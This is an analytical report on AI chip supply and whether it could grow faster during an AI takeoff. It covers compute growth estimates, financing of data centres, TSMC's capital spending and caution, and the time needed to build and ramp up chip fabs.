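# Could the supply of AI chips grow faster during an AI takeoff?

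## What compute is and how fast it is growing

Compute is the computing power available for AI. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are processors built to do vast numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Training and running an AI model consists mostly of these operations. Examples of AI chips include Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium.

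The supply of these chips could affect a takeoff, a period in which AI does much of the work of improving AI and progress may speed up sharply. AI could then become valuable enough to justify buying far more chips than anyone buys today. But chip factories take years to build, so it is unclear whether production could increase in response before the takeoff ended.

Compute supply already grows very fast, so "accelerate" needs a strict definition. Suppose chipmakers produce 100 units of computing power this year, 250 next year and 625 the year after. The yearly increase rises from 150 to 375, but this is steady exponential growth because the growth rate stays at 2.5× a year. Supply accelerates only if that multiplier rises, say from 2.5× a year to 4×.

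### From chip design to data centre

Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei all design AI chips, and designing a cutting-edge one takes a year or more, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the policy institute IAPS. Most designers then send their files to another company's fab, or chip factory. A leading-edge fab makes the most advanced generation of chips. It makes them on wafers, thin silicon discs that are typically 300 mm across and hold many chips each. The yield is the share of those chips that work.

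The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. The most complex machine in its fabs is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tool, which prints the finest patterns on the silicon. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes these tools. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most HBM. TSMC joins the processor and memory into one unit in a step called advanced packaging, and calls its version CoWoS. The finished units go into servers in data centres, which must supply electricity and cooling. A single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load.

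Every link in the supply chain has its own lead time, the time between deciding to build something and having it in use. Production "scales only as fast as the slowest link", according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI.

### Three factors behind the supply

It helps to break a year's production of AI compute into three parts:

$$\text{AI compute per year} = \text{leading-edge wafers} \times \text{share used for AI} \times \text{computing power per wafer}$$

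The last term, computing power per wafer, combines how many chips fit on a wafer, what share of them work (the yield), and how powerful each working chip is. Because the terms multiply, so do their growth factors. As a made-up example, if wafer output grew 1.2× in a year, AI's share of it 1.4× and computing power per wafer 1.5×, AI compute would grow about 2.5×.

Each factor can speed up in a different way. Making more wafers requires more fabs and more machines to fill them. AI's share of wafers can grow much sooner, because AI companies only need to outbid the makers of phones and other electronics for existing capacity. But that share cannot exceed 100%, so if AI used an eighth of the wafers, this factor could rise at most eightfold. Computing power per wafer grows through better designs, finer manufacturing and higher yield. These gains will only produce more usable AI chips if memory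 and packaging keep pace, because a processor cannot work without memory.

Total computing power grows both when more chips are shipped and when the average chip is more powerful. Broadcom, which supplies Google with TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Their combined computing power doubled because the mix also shifted towards more powerful chips, which raised the average power per chip by a factor of about 1.2.

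### How fast compute is growing

Chip companies do not consistently disclose how many chips they sell, so any global figure is an estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, covers the five designers that account for the large majority of AI compute. It leaves out smaller chip lines such as Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA.

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates sales using methods that vary by company. For Nvidia and AMD, it divides revenue by an estimated average price. For Google, it works back from Broadcom's earnings. Its Amazon figures rest mainly on two very large data centres that hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, and its Huawei figures combine the estimates of outside analysts. The Nvidia estimates can be checked against figures from the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who disclosed sales outside China of 4 million Hopper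 and 3 million Blackwell chips through October 2025. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so it is somewhat high for Hopper and about 15% low for Blackwell. Most of the database's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of roughly two. This large uncertainty about the level of supply matters less for growth, because an error that inflates every quarter by the same proportion doesn't change the growth rate.

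Because chips differ so much in strength, the database measures them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion is based on the peak number of 8-bit operations each chip can do per second. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The database counts chips once they are delivered and ready to install, which may be some time before they run in a data centre.

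In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly 6×, as demand for Nvidia's new H100 surged after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. By the definition above, the supply of compute decelerated after 2023, even though each year's output was far larger than the last. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recently begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, and had booked no revenue from it by the end of its July quarter.

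Epoch AI earlier reported a shorter doubling time of seven months, but the two results are compatible. The earlier figure comes from fitting a single exponential trend to quarterly sales from 2022 onwards, which gave growth of 3.3× a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. That period includes the surge, so the single trend overstates recent growth. The rows of Epoch AI's table add up to about 91,000 H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2022 and about 534,000 a year later, nearly six times as many. From the third quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, the quarterly total rose from about 1.4 million to 3.9 million, a factor of 2.9.

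In an older series that covers only Nvidia chips, Epoch AI found that total computing power had grown about 2.3× a year since 2019, which makes 2023 look even more like an exception.

### Additions and the stock

These growth rates mostly describe compute additions, the computing power produced in a given period. The compute stock is the total computing power of all chips in existence. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents when the database launched.

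If yearly additions *A* have grown by a steady factor *g* for a long time, and no chip ever retires, the stock is

$$A\left(1 + \frac{1}{g} + \frac{1}{g^2} + \dots\right) = A \cdot \frac{g}{g-1}$$

With *g* at 2.5, the stock is 1.67 times the latest year's additions, so chips from the past year make up 60% of all AI compute, and chips from the past two years 84%. Leaving retirements out of the database therefore does little harm, and a change in production would soon show up in the stock. If the growth of additions jumped from 2.5× to 5× a year, the stock would grow 4× in the first year. If additions stopped growing, the stock would still grow 1.6× that year, and more slowly after that.

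In practice growth has not been steady, and the stock of compute and annual additions to it can grow at different rates. During 2025, by Epoch AI's count, the stock tripled, while additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. The stock grew faster because so little compute had been added before the 2023 surge.

A leading AI developer's compute can also grow faster than the world's total for as long as other firms hold most of the chips. Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising about 4× a year and OpenAI's about 3×, according to Epoch AI. Once a few developers hold most of the chips, their compute growth has to slow towards the growth rate of total chip production.

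Operations per second also don't fully measure how useful a chip is. Running a trained model, or inference, depends heavily on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the world's chip capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6× in a year, while total operations per second grew 2.6×. H100-equivalents therefore understate recent growth, at least for this kind of work.

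### Spending and price-performance

Growth in compute is also the product of growth in spending on chips and growth in their price-performance, the computing power bought per dollar. Multiplying the two gives a rough check on the 2.5× figure.

Epoch AI has estimated both spending and price-performance. Its spending figures, in constant 2025 dollars, sum to about $120 billion for 2024 and $196 billion for 2025, a rise of 1.6×. Price-performance has improved by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Multiplying the two growth rates gives about 2.4×, or 2.2× to 2.7× across that interval. This agrees well with the direct count, but the two estimates are not fully independent because both draw on the same sales data. On these numbers, slightly more than half of the growth comes from higher spending and the rest from better price-performance.

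The 49% is an average of uneven yearly gains. Price-performance hardly changed from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell chips became dominant. Chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, so the calculation for that year alone gives additions growth of about 3.1×. That figure is also a little high relative to the H100-equivalent count because it weights operations by their number of bits. The longer-term gains are smaller. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s, or 1.32× a year. With spending growth of 1.6×, that slower pace would give additions growth of about 2.1×.

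The same data help explain the surge of 2023, when spending on AI chips rose from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter to $15.5 billion in the fourth. Price-performance was almost flat, so buyers got more compute mainly by buying more chips. A leading-edge fab takes more than nine months to build, so the extra wafers most likely came from existing capacity. If so, the surge was largely a rise in AI's share of that capacity.

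More spending buys more compute only if more wafers go to AI or each wafer yields more compute, so spending is not a fourth factor in the production identity. If neither happens, the extra demand raises chip prices and price-performance falls. Chip purchases are part of capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets. Here, capex also includes the servers, buildings and power equipment around the chips.

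### Three ways AI could feed back into its own progress

The reason to expect a break from these trends is that AI might improve the things that improve AI. In the software loop, AI finds better methods for building AI, and the resulting systems find still better methods, all on existing chips. In the chip technology loop, AI designs chips that provide more computing power per wafer, and those chips run better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, which increases the number of wafers, and the additional chips run more AI and more robots.

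The software loop does not change the production identity. It works through algorithmic progress, the part of AI's improvement that comes from better methods rather than more compute. A takeoff of this kind would still depend on the chip supply, because researchers usually cannot tell by thought alone whether a new training method works. They have to train models with and without it and compare the results, sometimes at several sizes, because a gain in a small model can vanish in a large one. Epoch AI counts compute as essential for the experiments behind further progress as well as for large training runs. Experiment compute, the computing power that developers set aside for such tests, comes out of the same stock of chips that trains the final models and serves paying users, so a very large staff of AI researchers would still compete for chips.

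## From AI revenue to spending on chips and data centres

AI developers pay for little of their computing power with money they have already earned. They sign contracts to rent it for years ahead, and other firms borrow against those contracts to buy the chips and build the data centres. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (Patel and Dean, 2025) estimates that in 2025 the computing systems built for OpenAI and Anthropic cost about $100 billion, roughly five times the two companies' combined revenue. Spending can therefore rise before revenue does. If investors saw AI speeding up its own development, they could fund many more chip orders within months.

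The money passes through several firms before it reaches a chip factory. A developer signs a long lease, and lenders advance money against the promised payments. A cloud firm, or a company set up for the purpose, orders chips from a designer such as Nvidia or Broadcom, and the designer orders wafers from TSMC. TSMC then decides whether to increase output at its existing fabs or build new ones. Each firm makes its own guess about future demand, so a surge of money at the start of the chain can shrink before it reaches TSMC.

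### How Anthropic financed its chips

In November 2025 Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its sales were running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt funding the plan. Lenders arranged much of this debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. AI XPV Platform, a company created solely for this transaction, borrows the money from investors led by Apollo-managed funds. It buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the amount they have at risk roughly tracks the hardware they could seize after a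 default.

If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, could take over the lease or have the racks sold. It would then cover most of what the protected lenders were still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. Lenders holding the remaining $4.5 billion of debt have no such protection and are repaid last.

| Debt | Amount | Interest rate | Protection after a default |
|---|---|---|---|
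| Chips, tranche A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Ahead of B in the queue, with Broadcom's support |
| Chips, tranche A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Ahead of B in the queue, with Broadcom's support |
| Chips, tranche B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last in the queue, without Broadcom's support |
| Lake Mariner data centre | $3.2 billion | 7.75% | Google's conditional support for the rent |

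Broadcom's promise lowers the interest rate by at most 2.75 percentage points, the gap between A2 and B. Part of that gap exists because B lenders also demand extra interest for being repaid last. On $24 billion of debt, 2.75 points comes to $660 million a year. The B rate also suggests that B lenders don't think a default is probable. They rely on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the racks, and a premium of that size would be too small to compensate them for a probable default.

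Separate project companies also borrowed about $15.2 billion, before construction began, to build data centres for the chips at five sites with a total capacity of 1.43 gigawatts. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Lenders to the Lake Mariner site in the table still charge 7.75% interest, which Epoch AI attributes to the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support. Debt per gigawatt is about three times as high for chips as for buildings.

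Broadcom and Google thus carry much of the risk without providing most of the cash. They agreed to this because both profit when developers use more TPUs. A slump in demand for AI would therefore hurt their sales just as the guarantees fell due.

### Where the money stops

Most of the money that buyers spend on AI chips does not reach a chip factory. TSMC's revenue in 2025 was $122 billion, and AI processors brought in a "high-teens" percentage of it, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026). That is about $22 billion. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips that year by Epoch AI's count, so TSMC received roughly 11 cents of each dollar. TSMC put about a third of its total revenue into capex. If it put the same share of its AI revenue into capex, fewer than 4 cents of each dollar spent on AI chips went into new fabs and machines at TSMC.

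Chip designers keep the largest share. On Patel and Dean's figures, Nvidia turned about half of its $200 billion of revenue in 2025 into profit, using only a fifth of TSMC's capacity. Memory makers take another share, and could charge much more in 2026 than before. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 59.9% in 2025 to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. But its finance chief, Wendell Huang, attributed the increase to cost savings and fuller factories, and called its pricing "strategic, not opportunistic". If TSMC charges less than buyers would pay, more of the scarcity value of its wafers goes to designers and the owners of finished chips.

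Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, probably because of demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to pay the rival developer xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025, though the deal added no chips to the world's stock. High rents make owning chips more profitable and so encourage more orders, but those orders increase supply only if TSMC and the other manufacturers can fill them.

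TSMC's capital expenditure (capex) has grown more slowly than its customers'. According to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, hyperscalers (the large cloud and internet companies) raised their capex from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025, and analysts expect $777 billion in 2026, 3.2 times the 2024 figure. TSMC's capex rose from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025, and its 2026 budget is $60–64 billion, about 2.1 times the 2024 figure. Each dollar also buys less capacity, because capacity for a given number of wafers costs substantially more in the newest generation than in the one before.

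The same pattern appeared within 2026. Between January and July, analysts raised their estimate of hyperscalers' AI capex for the year by 50%, from about $485 billion to $730 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). Over the same months TSMC raised the midpoint of its own capex budget by 15%, from $54 billion to $62 billion, which Morningstar interpreted as a response to hyperscalers' higher budgets for 2027. So TSMC responds to its customers' plans, but raises its budget by a much smaller percentage. In October it raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44%, from close to 30% in January, but left its capex budget unchanged, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported. Less than a quarter of the year remained, so that budget could hardly have changed much. Forecasts for 2027 are more informative. They range from an average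 of $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey to $90 billion at the bank UBS, according to Zhang, in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language report on TSMC's October earnings call. Even $90 billion would be only about 45% more than the 2026 budget.

### Cheap fabs and cautious chipmakers

Patel and Dean call this a "fab capex overhang". Fabs are among the most expensive factories ever built, yet they cost little compared with what buyers already pay for the chips. Nvidia's 2025 profit could have covered all of TSMC's capex from the previous three years, including what went into phone and computer chips. The gap has since widened. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capex of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than three times what TSMC plans to spend in the whole year.

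So if money were the only obstacle, buyers could easily pay for many more fabs. Patel and Dean make the same argument about other suppliers. The largest gas turbine makers expect to sell about 100 gigawatts of capacity for $100 billion over five years. If data-centre owners paid twice that for faster delivery, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of the turbine makers' capital spending at current rates. Power generation is only about 7% of the cost of a data centre, so doubling its price might be worthwhile to get expensive chips running sooner.

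Suppliers hesitate to expand because they will still own a new factory long after filling the orders that justified it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a fab costs $20 billion and earns $5 billion a year when full, so it takes four years to pay for itself. If demand collapses after two years, the owner has recovered only half the cost and is left with an idle factory. Suppliers' decisions therefore depend less on how high demand is today than on how long they expect it to last. In the early 2000s, turbine makers expanded to meet a predicted boom in electricity demand. The boom never came, and the excess capacity nearly bankrupted them.

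TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described the same fear in January 2026. Asked whether demand for AI was real, he said he was "also very nervous about it", and that careless investment would be "a big disaster to TSMC". He had spent three or four months questioning his customers and the cloud companies that buy from them. They showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, which satisfied him. By October TSMC was sending its own teams to check construction and power at American data-centre sites, according to Zhang's transcript.

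In July TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona. When an analyst asked for the timetable, Wei said it would depend on the market, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The announcement is weaker evidence of future supply than its size suggests, because TSMC can slow the work if demand is lower than expected.

TSMC's market position probably adds to its caution. Customers that cannot get enough wafers from TSMC have few other suppliers, so it loses little by building somewhat too few fabs but bears most of the cost of building too many. There are signs that this is changing. Wei said in October that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others, and the company was in talks about running Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk's companies plan to build. But according to *台积电季度净利润创新高* (Zheng, 2026), another Chinese report on the October results, the gap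 between demand and supply remained large. Wei could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests as fast as TSMC expanded.

Buyers can take on part of the risk by making commitments in advance. In the example above, a $10 billion guarantee would protect the fab's owner against a collapse after two years, and would equal about 5% of what the four companies spent in a single quarter. These companies already make very large commitments. By the end of September 2026, Google alone had promised $924 billion of future purchases and a further $152 billion in leases and other obligations, though not all of this money goes towards chips. In a takeoff, customers would have stronger evidence to show chipmakers and more money for guarantees. This would probably bring forward the decision to build a new fab, but not its opening date, since construction takes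 years.

### How leading labs can outgrow the world's supply

A leading developer can get more chips without waiting for new fabs by taking over chips that other firms would have used. Epoch AI tentatively estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. The total was probably under half even with xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta included. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, to image, video and biology models, and to the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

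If a group of labs starts with a share $s$ of the world's compute, and its compute grows by a factor $g_L$ each year while the world's grows by $g_W$, its share after $t$ years is

$$s \left(\frac{g_L}{g_W}\right)^t$$

In an example from Epoch AI, two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. If the world's total grew more slowly, at 2.5× a year, which is close to the recent growth rate of additions, they would reach 80% sooner, in three years.

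The two labs could therefore get more compute during a takeoff without any new factories. If their share rose from 20% to 80%, their compute would quadruple, and the Colossus deal shows that a lab can rent a whole data centre from a competitor if it pays enough. This would not speed up chip production, but it would give more chips to the people and systems that do AI research. Google and Meta would only give up capacity for a very high price, because they earn a great deal from the chips that run their advertising and they develop frontier models of their own. The labs can also make this gain only once. If they spend the next few years taking over other firms' chips, there will be few left to take over in a later takeoff.

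Once the reserve is gone, a lab can keep quadrupling its compute only if the whole industry quadruples its compute too. Epoch AI calculates that the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year, even after allowing for better chips.

### How long spending could keep growing

Epoch AI expected total AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Hyperscalers' capex has been growing about 70% a year. The table assumes that total AI capex grows at that rate from $1 trillion in 2026, and that world output grows 3% a year from about $120 trillion. The last column gives the analysts' consensus for hyperscalers only, as reported by Vanguard.

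| Year | AI capex at 70% growth | Share of world output | Consensus for hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.0 trillion | 0.8% | $0.8 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.7 trillion | 1.4% | $1.1 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.9 trillion | 2.3% | $1.2 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.9 trillion | 3.7% | $1.1 trillion |
| 2030 | $8.4 trillion | 6.2% | $1.2 trillion |

By 2030, the extrapolated spending is seven times the analysts' consensus forecast. Analysts have underestimated this spending before, as their upward revisions during 2026 show, so their flat forecast is weak evidence that growth will stop. But it shows that investors have not planned for the trend to continue.

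Spending 6% of world output on AI capex would be extraordinary but possible. The world invests roughly a quarter of its output in everything from housing to power stations, and AI would need a large part of that. Sustaining the same growth rate would soon become difficult, because AI capex would reach 10% of world output in 2031, 17% in 2032 and 28% in 2033, which is more than the share that goes to all investment today.

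In 2030, AI capex would rise by $3.4 trillion, while 3% growth would add about $3.9 trillion to the world economy. In 2031, AI capex would rise by $5.8 trillion, while 3% growth would add $4.1 trillion. From then on, either people and governments would have to cut other spending or the economy would have to grow faster. Even with all other spending frozen, world output would have to grow by about 4% in 2031, 7% in 2032, 11% in 2033 and 17% in 2034. To hold AI capex at a fixed share of output while it grew 70% a year, output would also have to grow 70% a year.

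In Patel and Dean's most optimistic scenario, AI automates much of the economy and drives world economic growth to 30% in 2035. In their pessimistic scenario, investment growth crashes around 2029, then settles at 5% a year from 2032. A later section covers economic models such as GATE, which can be used to study whether the optimistic scenario would repay investors.

If growth accelerated beyond its present rate, spending would reach the ceiling sooner. Suppose additions to the compute stock grew 4× a year, up from about 2.5×. With price-performance improving by 1.3× to 1.5× a year, spending would have to grow 2.7× to 3× a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2026, it would reach $7–9 trillion in 2028, two years earlier than on the trend. More money alone could therefore support an acceleration for two or three years at most, unless AI had already begun to transform economic growth or chips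 were improving much faster.

### Whether finance is already a limit

The ceiling on world output is some years away, but the hyperscalers are now reaching the limit of their own cash. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to early 2026, capex at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before investment, grew about 23% a year. If both trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

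The results for that quarter were close to the forecast. Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they took in, according to Fitzgerald. Over the previous twelve months, the four companies he tracks, which exclude Oracle, still had $62 billion left after capex, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Google's $9.1 billion shortfall was partly due to a European fine and a build-up of TPU stock for sale, so a single quarter can be misleading. If the trends in capex and cash flow continued for two years after the two crossed, capex would be 1.9 times cash flow, and outside investors would have to fund nearly half of capex.

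So far those investors have provided the money. The same five companies raised $255 billion in shares and bonds in the first months of 2026, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (June 2026). Alphabet alone sold $85 billion of new shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. All five remain profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its useful life, which is six years for Google's servers. Epoch AI concludes from the Anthropic case that finance is unlikely to be what limits leading labs' compute in the near term. Anthropic's revenue has since supported the lenders' judgement, running at more than $47 billion a year by May 2026.

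It is less clear that AI labs could raise much larger sums this way. Most of Anthropic's lenders also relied on Broadcom's guarantee, and few companies are large enough to provide one like it. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts of systems by 2028. At the cost of the first deal, that would require close to $700 billion of debt, and guarantees on the same scale would expose Broadcom to nearly $600 billion of possible losses. Later deals will have to depend more on the labs' own credit, which Epoch AI expects to improve as their revenue grows and they build a record of payments.

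The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank is concerned that this makes trouble in one area more likely to spread to another. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank put hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion, and expected them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank also thought that AI's demand for capital might be pushing up interest rates worldwide. These concerns do not show that lenders have stopped lending, and the Bank acknowledged that AI investment was supporting global growth.

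The Bank's warning and Epoch AI's conclusion are consistent, because credit based on expected revenue is plentiful until expectations change. A takeoff would probably raise AI revenue quickly, giving lenders better reason to fund the next round of chips. The greater danger is that investors lose confidence in the years before a takeoff. Hyperscalers would then cut their orders, and TSMC would postpone fabs, as it has left itself free to do in Arizona. A takeoff a few years later would begin with fewer factories, and even with unlimited credit, chipmakers could not build the missing ones quickly.

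## How long a chip factory takes to build

A new leading-edge fab generally takes three to five years to reach full output after a company decides to build it, according to TSMC's C.C. Wei. When an analyst asked him about Elon Musk's Terafab in April 2026, he said that building a fab takes two to three years, and that it then takes "another one to two years to ramp it up" (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). During the ramp, the fab processes more wafers each month and a growing share of its chips work.

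A new generation of chip technology takes even longer. TSMC names its generations after ever smaller lengths, such as 5, 3 and 2 nanometres. The company says it now takes five to seven years to develop a generation, build capacity for it and ramp up production.

Spending on fabs therefore adds little supply at first. In January 2026, Wei expected TSMC's capital spending that year to add almost no output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. He expected the larger increase in 2028 and 2029.

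### From permit to full output

The first three rows of the table give construction times in different regions from Exyte, an engineering company that designs and builds fabs, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. The delivery time for machines is a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, and the ramp figure comes from Wei's rule.

| Stage | Taiwan | United States |
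|---|---|---|
| Permits and design | 6–13 months | 14–20 months |
| Construction | 13 months | 24 months |
| Exyte's total | 19 months | 38 months |
| Delivery of machines (overlaps with the above) | 12–18 months | 12–18 months |
| Ramp to full output | 12–24 months | 12–24 months |

Exyte's totals assume that construction starts at the earliest date in the range for permits and design. If permits and design took the longest time in that range, a project would take 26 months in Taiwan and 44 in the United States. None of these totals includes the production ramp. Wei's figure of two to three years is longer than Exyte's 19 months for Taiwan, probably because it also covers installing and testing the machines.

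A leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion, of which the structure accounts for $4–6 billion and machines for most of the rest. Construction takes 30–40 million hours of labor, or a year's work for 15,000–20,000 people at 2,000 hours each. Finishing in 13 months instead of 24 requires nearly twice as many workers.

*TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) divides the construction of TSMC's factories into three stages. Contractors first lay the foundations and put up the steel frame and outer walls. They then install the electrical systems, the pipes and the cleanroom, a hall with almost no dust in its air. Finally, they connect the machines. A typical cleanroom holds about 2,000 machines, and each needs around 50 connections to power, gases and other supplies, or about 100,000 in total.

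These stages mostly have to happen in order, because the cleanroom is built inside a closed building and the machines are installed in the cleanroom. But a company can apply for permits before it has raised the money, and order machines before the building exists. In Taiwan, where construction takes only 13 months, a company may have to order a machine with an 18-month delivery time five months before breaking ground for it to arrive on time.

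Once the machines are connected, engineers test each one and adjust it until its results match those of machines in existing fabs, a step called qualification. TSMC uses AI to compare and fine-tune large numbers of machine settings. This has cut the time needed to validate new machines and reach high-volume production by more than 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*.

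The ramp is harder to speed up, because each wafer goes through about 5,000 steps. If a step took half an hour on average, including the wait for a free machine, one wafer would take about 104 days. Engineers who changed an early step might wait months to see the effect on finished chips. They can run many trials side by side and inspect wafers along the way, but they would still get only three or four full rounds of trial and error a year.

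Much of this work consists of finding and removing the causes of defects. If defects fall at random on the wafer, the share of chips without any is roughly

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the chip. Suppose a new fab starts with 0.2 defects per square centimetre. A phone chip of 1 cm² then has a yield of 82%, but an AI processor of 8 cm² has a yield of only 20%. If engineers halve the number of defects, the phone chip's yield rises to 90% and the AI processor's to 45%. The same wafers now provide more than twice as many AI processors. In practice the difference is smaller, because designers can switch off faulty parts of a large chip and sell the rest. Still, a fab that is ready for phone chips may need many more months before it is good at making AI processors.

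### Taiwan and Arizona

American fabs take longer partly because permits take about twice as long as in Taiwan, which sets maximum times for some approvals. Taiwanese crews also work around the clock, and have built so many fabs that they need less detailed drawings. Tom's Hardware reported that construction costs about twice as much in the United States, while machines cost about the same. If the structure made up a quarter of the cost of a Taiwanese fab, doubling the structure's cost would raise the total by 25%. The extra 19 months probably matter more for chip supply than the extra cost.

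TSMC decided in 2020 to build its first Arizona fab. It held a ceremony for the arrival of the first machines in December 2022 and began high-volume production in the last quarter of 2024. Getting from the decision to high-volume production took about four years, including two after the first machines arrived.

The second Arizona fab is moving faster. TSMC had completed the building by January 2026 and planned to bring in the machines that year. Focus Taiwan (2026) reported that production would start in the second half of 2027 instead of 2028. By October, according to Zhang, TSMC had narrowed this to the third quarter of 2027. Production should therefore start less than two years after the first machines arrive. In January TSMC was still applying for a permit for the fourth fab, but by its technology symposium later in 2026 it was building both the third and the fourth.

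Some of this improvement comes from experience. The contractors TSMC brought from Taiwan for the first fab now know the site. Later fabs also share some of the first fab's infrastructure. An earlier American venture, WaferTech in Washington State, went much worse. TSMC set it up in 1996 and needed four years to get its operations running normally.

In October 2024 the head of TSMC Arizona reported that early yield at the first fab was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues point out that TSMC had already made chips with the same 4-nanometre process in Taiwan for more than two years, so engineers had removed many causes of defects before the process reached Arizona. They add that the first Arizona products were mostly small chips of about 1 cm², whereas the Taiwanese fabs were making Nvidia processors of almost 8 cm². By the formula above,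 small chips have a much higher yield even when the fab is no better. The result shows that TSMC can copy a mature process to a new country, but it is weak evidence of how fast an American fab could ramp up a new process.

Local supply remains a weakness in Arizona. Most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers have no plants there, and TSMC, which handles its own gases in Taiwan, depends on an outside company, Linde, for them in Arizona. An outage at Linde's plant sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars.

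### More fabs at once

TSMC has increased the number of fabs it builds far more than it has shortened the time for each. It builds large sites in phases, each with its own fab building and utility plant. In 2025 and 2026 it built or converted nine phases a year, up from an average of four, according to Tom's Hardware. In October 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said nearly 25 projects were under way worldwide. They include 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants that TSMC plans to build in Taiwan over several years.

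TSMC intends to start 2-nanometre production in five phases within the first year, and expects 45% more output than the 3-nanometre generation had in its first year. If press reports about that earlier ramp are right, 2-nanometre output would reach about 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. TSMC plans to raise this capacity by 70% a year through 2028, which would bring it to about 260,000 wafers a month. That is exceptionally fast growth for wafer output, though it starts from a low base. TSMC's total capacity, which includes older generations, has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, according to a Korean report on the October earnings call (Park 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*).

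The time savings for a single fab are smaller. TSMC validates machines more quickly and transfers a new process from one fab to another 20% faster than it did for the 3-nanometre generation. If validation took six months, a 20% saving would bring production forward by about five weeks. Starting several phases together may also speed up learning, because engineers collect more data on defects in each round, though the wafers still have to pass through all 5,000 steps.

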